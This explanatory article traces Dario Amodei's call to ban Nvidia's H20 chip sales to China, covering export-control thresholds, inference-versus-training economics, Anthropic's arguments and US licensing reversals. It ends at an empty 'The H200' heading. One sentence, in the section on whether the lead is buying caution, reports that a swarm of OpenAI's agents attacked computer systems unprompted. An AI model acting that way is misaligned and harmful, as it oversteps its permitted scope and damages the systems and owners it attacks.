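# Dario Amodei's call to ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China

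## The H20 chip and what Amodei said about it

The H20 is an AI chip the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. Nvidia cut the chip's computing power to just under the limit in US export controls (rules that forbid selling a product abroad or require a government license for it) and kept its memory fast. On January 29, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the United States to ban sales of the H20 to China.

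Amodei called for the ban in one sentence of a long essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that H20s are less efficient for training (producing a model by adjusting its internal numbers over large amounts of data) but more efficient for sampling, or inference (running the finished model to produce output). He added that they "are still allowed, although I think they should be banned." The sentence gives no reason for the ban that is specific to the chip. Amodei and Anthropic gave reasons over the next six months, but their wording was not entirely consistent, mostly because the chip's efficiency differs between training and inference.

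*DeepSeek's Lesson*, a February 2025 commentary from the policy research organization RAND, also supports restricting chips like the H20, describing such restrictions as "vital."

### The rules Nvidia designed around

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing Chinese military modernization and surveillance. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. These included the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the H800 and Nvidia's later redesigns.

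Slower links turned out to be a weak obstacle. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that Anthropic noticed "quite early" that there were ways to work around them when training a model. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models prompted his essay, says it trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s. That figure appears in *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

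BIS closed the H800 gap in October 2023. As the National Law Review noted at the time, the new rule dropped link speed as a test. In its place the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives each chip two scores. "Total processing performance" is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. "Performance density" is that score divided by the area of the chip. A data-center chip falls under the rule if it meets any one of these conditions:

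- a performance score of 4,800 or more;
- a score of 2,400 or more, with a density of at least 1.6;
- a score of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2.

(Above a density of 5.92 the chip lands in the stricter of the rule's two tiers.)

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below 2,400. Its density is 2.9, also below 3.2, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, which published the chip's details on November 9, eight days before the rule took effect.

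| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Total processing performance | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The export rules did not restrict the specifications in the bottom three rows. BIS wrote that it wanted to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications," and it chose scores that track how well a chip trains. Neither score counts memory, and after October 2023 the rules no longer limited link speed. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, along with full-speed links, without affecting the chip's legal status.

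In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. As IFP pointed out, the restriction did not cover memory already packaged with a chip, so a Chinese company that could not import the memory by itself could still import an H20 with 96 GB of it.

Although the H20 was still allowed, a separate rule bars exports of many chips, including the H20, for use in Chinese supercomputers, whether or not the chip itself exceeds the export limits. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one data center would count as a supercomputer under this rule, and argued that large Chinese orders were probably illegal already. Amodei's essay does not discuss the rule, because he was writing about the limits on the chip itself.

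### Why one chip can be poor at training and good at inference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each. When the chip is serving a single user, reading the parameters takes far longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, limits how fast the model writes.

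A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB, and a chip must read all of it to generate each token for a single user. An H20 reads 4.0 TB per second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens per second for that user. An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, which limits it to about 48. The H20 is therefore 19% faster, close to the "over 20%" advantage in inference that Patel and colleagues gave. Neither chip uses much of its computing capacity for this task. Generating 57 tokens per second takes about 8 trillion operations per second, which is about 5% of what the H20 can do. The H100 would use less than 1% of its capacity.

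Training is different because the text already exists. The chip can push thousands of tokens through the model together, and each parameter it fetches serves all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would then take 4.2 × 10²³ operations. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest post on ChinaTalk, puts the share of a chip's peak speed that developers actually get in training at 30 to 50%. At 40%, the job needs roughly 295,000 hours of H100 time or 1.97 million hours of H20 time, nearly seven times as many. (This treats the two chips as equally easy to keep busy, which is generous to the H20, since a cluster seven times larger is harder to coordinate.)

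The H20's 20% lead in inference also depends on how many users it serves at once. A company can process many users' requests as a batch, so that one pass through the model's parameters produces a token for every user. Each added user requires more arithmetic, but the chip fetches the parameters only once per pass. In the 70-billion-parameter example, with 16-bit arithmetic, the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 18 users and levels off near 1,060 tokens per second in total. The H100 overtakes it at around 22 users and levels off at about 7,060. With 8-bit arithmetic, both limits double and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. Somala, who favors a ban, likewise says the H20's advantage holds "at low batch sizes."

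Long texts, by contrast, favor the H20. As a model writes, it keeps a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, which the chip must read again for each new token. The cache grows with the text, taking up memory and limiting how many users fit in a batch. It also keeps the chip waiting on memory even when the batch is large. The H20's extra capacity helps here. After loading the 70 GB model, it has 26 GB left for caches, while the H100 has 10 GB. Models that reason at length before answering produce such long texts. But DeepSeek had already found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90%, as Somala notes, and for short and medium texts that returns the advantage to chips with more computing power. How much better the H20 is at inference therefore depends a good deal on which model it runs and how many users it serves.

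### What Amodei and Anthropic said, January to July 2025

The subject of the January essay was DeepSeek. The company's V3 and R1 models had come close to American ones at a much lower reported cost, Nvidia's shares had dropped about 17%, and some commentators had concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei set out to rebut them. (His larger argument, about what happens if China obtains millions of chips, does not depend on the H20.)

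SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei discussed the H20 when he sorted these chips by legal status. Nvidia could never lawfully sell the H100 to China, so any that DeepSeek had were presumably smuggled. It could sell the H800 until October 2023, and DeepSeek's had probably shipped before then. It could still sell the H20 at the time. Amodei saw this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would have had only H100s, and he treated the H20 as a gap that the government had yet to close. The reported inventory is weak evidence. Amodei told ChinaTalk a week later that DeepSeek had not confirmed it, and Nvidia had described DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant."

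The essay mentions the H20 in only one sentence and in a parenthesis in the next, which repeats that the chip should be banned, so it is wrong to describe the essay as a case against the H20. Amodei also wrote that the H20 was a weaker chip for training.

A third error was Amodei's own, and he corrected it in a footnote. In interviews before the essay, he had said that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's." He called this "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting," because Hopper chips also include H800s and H20s, and added that the correction did not change the situation much. That seems fair for his point that DeepSeek had spent around $1 billion on chips and was not a low-budget operation. The correction matters more for training capacity, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed. The more of the 50,000 chips that were H20s, the further DeepSeek's capacity fell below that of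 50,000 H100s.

Amodei explained his reason for the ban in the ChinaTalk interview, which appeared on February 5. He called the H20 "not suitable for training" and concluded that DeepSeek could not have used it to make V3. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and its developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is inference. Amodei said H20s might have done some of this inference, and he recommended banning the chip because new models relied more and more on inference. He also wanted the controls to be narrow enough not to cover products like gaming consoles.

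Amodei said only that H20s might have helped with R1, and nobody outside DeepSeek could check. But the division of labor he described is used in practice, and engineers have since measured its effect. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, *StreamRL* (April 2025) kept the training step on H800s and moved the generation of attempts to 32 H20s in a different data center. Throughput for the same hardware cost rose by a factor of 1.23 to 1.31. Sending the updated model between the two sites took under 2% of the time, even for a model ten times larger. *RollArt* (December 2025) describes the same split as typical for systems that train AI agents.

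In *AReaL-Hex* (2025), Yan, Jiang and colleagues from two universities in Hong Kong and Beijing and the Chinese company Ant Group trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. They compared three sets of chips that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed set cut the running time by a factor of 1.49 to 2.67. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times better at generating attempts, and the H800 was 3.12 times better at the training step.

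Those ratios depend heavily on price. The team assumed $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. Without the price adjustment, a single H20 generated about 95% as much text as a single H800, which has the same memory bandwidth as an H100, while in the training step one H800 did the work of about nine H20s. The H20's 20% lead disappeared, as one would expect if the system was generating many attempts at once. For reinforcement learning, then, the H20 offered generation at nearly the H800's speed for about a third of the rent. These were small models, and the balance could shift at the scale of R1. Still, Amodei's February argument holds up: a chip that is bad at the training step can do a large share of the work in training a reasoning model.

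On March 6, 2025, in its recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the H20 "can be used to train and run powerful models." A month earlier, its chief executive had said that the chip was not suitable for training. In its next sentence, Anthropic conceded that H20s do worse than H100s at "initial training" but said they excel at sampling, which it called fundamental to advanced reinforcement learning. The two statements are consistent if "training" meant only the initial stage in February and included reinforcement learning in March.

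These descriptions do not fully agree, though. "Not suitable" suggests that it would make no sense to use H20s for a model's initial training. "Underperform," Anthropic's word in March, and "less efficient," Amodei's in January, suggest only that it would cost more. The specifications support the milder wording. An H20 runs the same calculations as an H100 at 15% of the speed, and a company can compensate by using more of them. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, may have done so. Its public code for a large model called Hunyuan-Large mentions training on H20s, although IFP cautions that the accompanying instructions cover only the later fine-tuning. Amodei was probably right that DeepSeek did not use H20s for V3, but DeepSeek's own account of using H800s is better evidence for that.

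The government restricted the H20 in April, which Anthropic welcomed as "an important step," but reversed course in July. Later that month, Anthropic published its response to the finished Action Plan and asked the administration to keep the controls. This time it did not mention reinforcement learning or training on H20s. It argued that the newest reasoning models do better when they can use more computing power on a task, that memory bandwidth limits how much they can use, and that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's bandwidth. It conceded that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, sold chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said Huawei struggled to make enough of them.

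In February, Amodei warned that H20s would help Chinese companies build better models. In July, he argued that the chips would let them get more out of the models they already had. The two arguments are compatible, and a chip that is good at generating text serves both purposes. But the July argument relies more on the claim that memory bandwidth limits text generation, which is only partly true. Bandwidth is the limit for small batches and long texts, but computing power is the limit when a company serves many users with short texts.

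If memory bandwidth makes the chip valuable, BIS would have to limit memory bandwidth, as IFP had proposed in April. Lowering the 2,400 threshold a little would have caught the H20, but Nvidia could have reduced the chip's computing power again and left the memory alone. The January essay and the July statement asked only for controls on the H20.

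## Why Amodei thinks chips will decide the contest with China

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that building the most powerful AI would take millions of chips, that China could not make enough good ones in time, and that export controls would therefore decide whether it got them. Banning H20 sales would cut off one of several ways China could get more chips.

### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

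Amodei thought AI would need more hardware, although many people had concluded the opposite when DeepSeek reported its low costs. Models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. He supposed, for example, that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware also keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability. A 2020 paper from his team had put the gain from better algorithms alone at 1.68-fold a year. By 2025 he guessed that the overall gain was about fourfold a year.

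In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $100 million to train solves 60% of important coding tasks. If training costs fall to a quarter, a developer can get the same performance for $25 million, or spend $100 million again and, on the same curve, reach about 72%. He argued that companies choose the stronger model because extra intelligence is worth more to them than the money saved. Spending on training had kept rising even as the cost of a given level of performance fell.

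He then calculated that DeepSeek-V3 was in line with this trend. Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's." With costs falling fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so one-eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than $48 million.

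That calculation slightly favors Amodei's side. Elsewhere in the essay he compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that interval the trend implies a cost 4.5 to 6.3 times lower, including the factor of two for quality, so V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than roughly $27 million to $38 million. He did not give Sonnet's cost, and the fourfold rate was his own guess, so V3 may have been slightly ahead of the trend or behind it. Neither supports the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The $6 million covered only the final training run and, as Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony, left out the hundreds of experiments that came before.

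R1, the reasoning model that caused the stock market panic, impressed Amodei less. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected fewer to be able to afford it once developers were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

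Amodei forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Three weeks earlier, in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece with the former White House official Matt Pottinger, Amodei (2025) had described such a system as "a country of geniuses contained in a data center." He was certain that several American companies would have the chips but unsure whether China would, and he described two outcomes.

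Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar," with both the United States and China having these systems. He did not expect that balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar," at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have such systems. Since AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become durable. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

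Amodei argued that smuggling would be much harder to hide at a larger scale. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and the controls were not designed to stop purchases of that size. A million chips at that price would cost $20 billion. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese-made chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would fall between 2026 and 2030.

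Critics challenged the claim that better models lead to national dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how a slight advantage in a model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances should matter so little in comparison. Amodei does consider some of these factors, and cites China's industrial base as one reason he thinks parity in AI would favor China. But he gives them no weight in the unipolar case, even though China would still have the same factories. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices.

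The two scenarios also leave out the case in which China has far fewer chips but stays only a few months behind, which was roughly the situation in late 2026.

### A lead as time for safety

Amodei had warned for years about companies racing each other to build AI, and ChinaTalk asked how he squared that with trying to beat China. He replied that the contest is dangerous when it is close. If the two countries are level, neither can slow down without falling behind, and opponents of safety laws can say that any delay would let China take the lead, an argument he called "absolutely correct." With a two-year lead, though, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

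A country can build such a lead by speeding up its own AI development or by slowing its rival's. Speeding up leaves less time for caution. Export controls widen the gap without this drawback, so Amodei preferred them, although he expected to need some acceleration as well. He was tentative about all of this and said the plan "may be futile." He also thought a lead of more than two years was not feasible.

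Amodei saw an easier solution among American companies, since one law can bind them all, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. He thought treaties might make things "10% safer" and were worth having, but he doubted that the two governments would hold back without compelling evidence of a danger to both. In the long run he wanted international rules for AI, negotiated while the United States was ahead, and he wanted China to share the benefits. For instance, American companies could rent their models to Chinese drug developers while blocking requests for help with weapons.

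### How the argument changed in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that selling AI chips to China would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Harvey, 2026, *Anthropic CEO: AI Chips for China Are Like Nukes for North Korea*). He was talking about the H200, which the Trump administration was opening to Chinese buyers and which is much stronger than the H20. The comparison fits his own argument poorly, because even one nuclear weapon is dangerous, while he had said a year earlier that he expected China to have tens of thousands of chips and that the danger began in the millions.

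His company's more formal statements were milder. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. This wording leaves open that other factors could also matter, including some that no government controls.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, presents two new scenarios. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls and by 2028 has models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it leaves the gaps open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference through faster adoption at home and cheap exports. The paper warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line," and describes an ongoing contest over intelligence, adoption and global sales.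 But it later calls the competition "in large part a race for compute," meaning computing power, and urges policymakers to "lock in" a lead during a window that may soon close, which is much like a finish line.

Amodei returned to the subject in July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business. In a statement on the company's website, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated one. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would have more powerful models than America, and he thought the most dangerous might be a model that China trained in secret for its army and never released. He asked instead for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation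 (training one model on the outputs of a more capable one), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

By July 2026, Amodei's claim about chips had become more modest. In January 2025, he had argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI. In July 2026, he wrote that China could not build *more powerful* models than the United States without American chips, but that distillation could bring it to within a few months of the American frontier. Controls that achieve this would stop China from overtaking the United States, but would not produce the unipolar world described in the original essay.

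### Whether talk of a race creates one

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma," a concept from international relations. In a security dilemma, one country takes a step it regards as defensive, a rival sees aggression and responds in kind, and both end up in an arms race that neither wanted. On this view, a prominent executive who insists that America must stay ahead gives China a reason to hurry. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay of September 2026 fits this pattern. Amodei is a private citizen and posted the essay on his own website, but *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry treated it as "further proof" that America sought technological hegemony.

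Amodei replies in the ChinaTalk interview that the race needs no encouragement, because AI has so much economic and military value that both countries will build it as fast as they can "by default." Anthropic adds that China began its big chip programs years before the export controls. This is good evidence that China wanted its own chip industry anyway, but weaker evidence on the critics' claim, which is about how fast China would have pursued the most powerful AI if nobody in America had described it as the key to military dominance.

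A second objection concerns cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI down will eventually require China's help, but also asks Washington to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He still thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling," but to bring China to a mutual deal.

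Amodei also sees the lead as leverage. He told ChinaTalk that a country negotiating from weakness would "just get dominated," while a leading America could afford to be magnanimous. He and Salib differ over what happens to the lead afterward. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, a position Salib expects China to refuse. The evidence so far is mostly inconclusive. Amodei said in 2025 that American officials who raised AI safety with China had met little interest, as he understood it. In the autumn of 2026, however, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though a hotline requires each side to give up far less than a slowdown would.

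The third objection is that America would use a lead to develop AI even faster. Amodei's own account of the industry supports this. If companies put all the money they save into building a stronger model, one would expect them to use extra time the same way. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was itself winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei never expected companies to slow down out of goodwill. His answer is to require it by law, and he argued that a lead over China would remove the best argument against doing so. That is plausible, but it makes the safety benefit of export controls depend on a law that Congress may never pass.

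### A growing chip gap and a small model gap

In a footnote to the January 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that the gap in chip numbers between DeepSeek and the major American companies would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centers. Available estimates suggest he was right about the direction. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the compute gap between the two countries appeared to be widening, and cited a study projecting an elevenfold American advantage if Washington tightened its controls.

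The gap between the models has not widened in the same way. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. DeepSeek-R1, the model that prompted Amodei's essay, was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. On this measure, the leading Chinese model of late 2026 was closer to the frontier at release than DeepSeek-R1 had been.

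Other evidence supports this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models in general about four months behind closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) said that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. None of these measures covers the models that companies in both countries keep private. The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in days stays the same if progress speeds up, as it did in 2026.

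Amodei's fourfold rate gives a rough idea of how much there is to explain. If China had one-eleventh of America's computing power and its stock of chips did not grow, it would need about 21 months of efficiency gains to match a given American model. A lag of 93 days corresponds to a disadvantage of only about 1.4 times. (The elevenfold figure assumes stricter controls than existed, and it compares whole countries instead of single companies, so the true discrepancy is probably smaller.)

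Anthropic explains the discrepancy by evasion and distillation. Chinese companies smuggle in some chips and rent others abroad. The paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025 Amodei had been "less immediately concerned" about rented chips, since a government can cut off access at any time, though he said the renting would eventually have to stop. Distillation lets a company with few chips copy much of what a company with many has learned. Amodei had declined to take a position on it in the January essay, but eighteen months later it was one of his main explanations for China's progress.

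Chinese models follow closely but do not lead, which fits the explanation. The same pattern would appear if ideas simply spread fast, through published research and people changing jobs, so that even a company that broke no rules could follow easily. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because its models are among those that Chinese companies copy. Even if the explanation is right, chip controls alone have not produced the lead that Amodei hoped for.

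Amodei's central claim would be wrong if a Chinese company reached an important capability before any American one, using only Chinese chips or a few tens of thousands of American ones. Distillation could not explain that result, because there would have been no model to copy. The claim would also be wrong if the gap between the two countries stayed at three months for a year or two after Washington had shut off both distillation and rented chips abroad. His timetable can be checked too, because the period he gave for the arrival of AI smarter than almost all humans ends at the close of 2027.

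### Whether the lead is buying caution

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He still wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

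The safety-buffer argument assumed a two-year lead, a quarter of which would go to safety. A quarter of the lead Raschka measured is 23 days. A slowdown of a year or two is several times longer than a three-month lead, so the lead would be lost unless China slowed down too. This is the center of the criticism that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate. He would go back to something like Amodei's plan only if China refused, holding China back while developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to it.

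In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic did take smaller steps on its own. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way. If each day of waiting delayed the American frontier by a full day, a 90-day wait would use up nearly the whole measured lead. The actual loss would be smaller because other research would continue.

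These steps are some evidence against the charge that a company in front will only go faster. They also weaken the case for the buffer, because Amodei called for caution and his company accepted some delay when the lead was about three months, not two years. A lead of a year or more, if controls produced one, would be a harder test. If American companies then shortened their safety testing, or Congress still refused to slow them down, the lead would not have led to the caution that Amodei gave as a reason for seeking it.

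## The Trump administration's decisions on chip sales to China

The Trump administration required a license for the H20 in April 2025, promised to grant licenses three months later, and in January 2026 opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200. These decisions are a poor guide to how many chips reached China, because Nvidia needs a license even for sales that policy permits, and a license does not oblige anyone in China to buy. Since the summer of 2025, the Chinese government has often held back deliveries more than the US government has.

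### The April 2025 license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced this on April 15 and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department was imposing the same requirement on the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and on equivalent chips.

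BIS imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a particular company to get a license without first publishing a rule. By July, BIS had still not issued a final rule to back up the letter, according to *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the policy by the research firm Rhodium Group.

The letter also used a new test that, unlike the 2023 limits, took memory into account. According to Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly filing, the April requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two.

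The government cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use H20s in a supercomputer, which US rules already restricted. The H20's fast memory and links make it easier to combine many of the chips. Amodei had instead cited the chip's use for inference. He called for a ban ten weeks before the letter, but neither the Commerce Department's statement nor Nvidia's account of the decision mentions him, and there is no public evidence that he caused it.

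The timing suggests another motive for the H20 restriction, which was to gain bargaining leverage with China. April 9 was also the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, shortly after China put export controls on seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In July, Rhodium noted, administration officials claimed for the first time that they had always meant the restriction as a bargaining chip. They may have been telling the truth, but by then they were defending a reversal and had a reason to present it as planned.

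### The July 2025 reversal

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later, the company announced that it was reapplying for H20 licenses. "The U.S. government has assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted," it wrote in a blog post quoted by Kurtenbach (2025), in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*. The April license requirement stayed in force, and Nvidia did not yet have a license to ship any H20s.

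Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision on television the next day. He said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chip, only "the fourth one down." He argued that China could build its own chips, so America should "keep one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack," according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China. A Trump official threw cold water*.

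Rhodium called this a "sliding scale," in which the United States sells better chips as Chinese ones improve. The Biden administration had instead tried to freeze China's access at a fixed level. Amodei's argument requires something closer to the freeze, because he wanted to limit the total computing power China could get during a few critical years, whoever made the chips. Rhodium also saw a problem with the sliding scale. If Huawei's progress leads Washington to relax its limits, Beijing has one more reason to support Huawei.

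Lutnick also suggested that the H20 was a concession in exchange for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths." The two statements conflict unless the policy changed in between. Semafor's *Nvidia resumes sale of AI chips to China* (2025) attributed the reversal largely to Nvidia's pleas and cited a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing took it as a gesture of good faith. Both the lobbying and the trade talks could have mattered, but the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

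Some of the objections came from Republicans. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was far better at inference than anything China could make and would substantially boost Chinese AI. Anthropic also protested. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but Congress left it out of the final law.

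### The 15% arrangement and Beijing's response

The government began reviewing H20 applications in late July and granted the first licenses in August. At the same time, officials told Nvidia that they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. Nvidia wrote in a filing that month that the government had not published a regulation "codifying such requirement" (Capital Brief). Nvidia also warned that any such request could expose it to litigation (Fortune, 2025).

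The revenue-sharing deal raised two obvious legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. The administration could argue that the constitutional ban doesn't apply because H20s are made in Taiwan and need not pass through an American state. It could also argue that a company that agrees to share revenue may not be paying a tax in the legal sense, but that is harder to argue when the company needs a license from the government it is paying.

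Chinese companies hardly bought the H20, so its sales there brought in very little money. In August 2025, Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues cleared up, according to Fortune. On its August 27 call with investors, the company said that some Chinese customers had licenses but that it had not shipped any chips under them (Nvidia's transcript, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized," and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool transcript, 2025).

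Nvidia's final revenue from the licensed H20s was about $60 million, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for the year that ended in January 2026. That was at most 3% of what Nvidia had hoped to sell in one quarter. The government's 15% share would have been about $9 million.

Beijing discouraged purchases in several ways. After members of Congress proposed mandatory tracking features for AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but later acknowledged that the question had put customers off. On September 15, 2025, China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that US export controls required. The regulator argued that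 this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Rhodium pointed out that China's 2024 energy-efficiency rules also technically prohibited installing H20s.

Nvidia wrote in August 2026 that it had been unable to sell its H20 inventory and that the Chinese government had "restricted" the sales. Nvidia was explaining poor sales to its shareholders, but they are hard to explain without such restrictions. Chinese companies had been increasing their H20 orders in early 2025, before the US government intervened, and they still needed computing power that autumn.

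The H20 is therefore not banned, but Nvidia needs a license to sell it to China or to a company headquartered there. Nvidia still listed that requirement in August 2026. The US government has shown that it will grant such licenses. The ban Amodei asked for effectively lasted from April to July 2025, and since then the Chinese government has been mainly responsible for keeping the chip out.

### The H200

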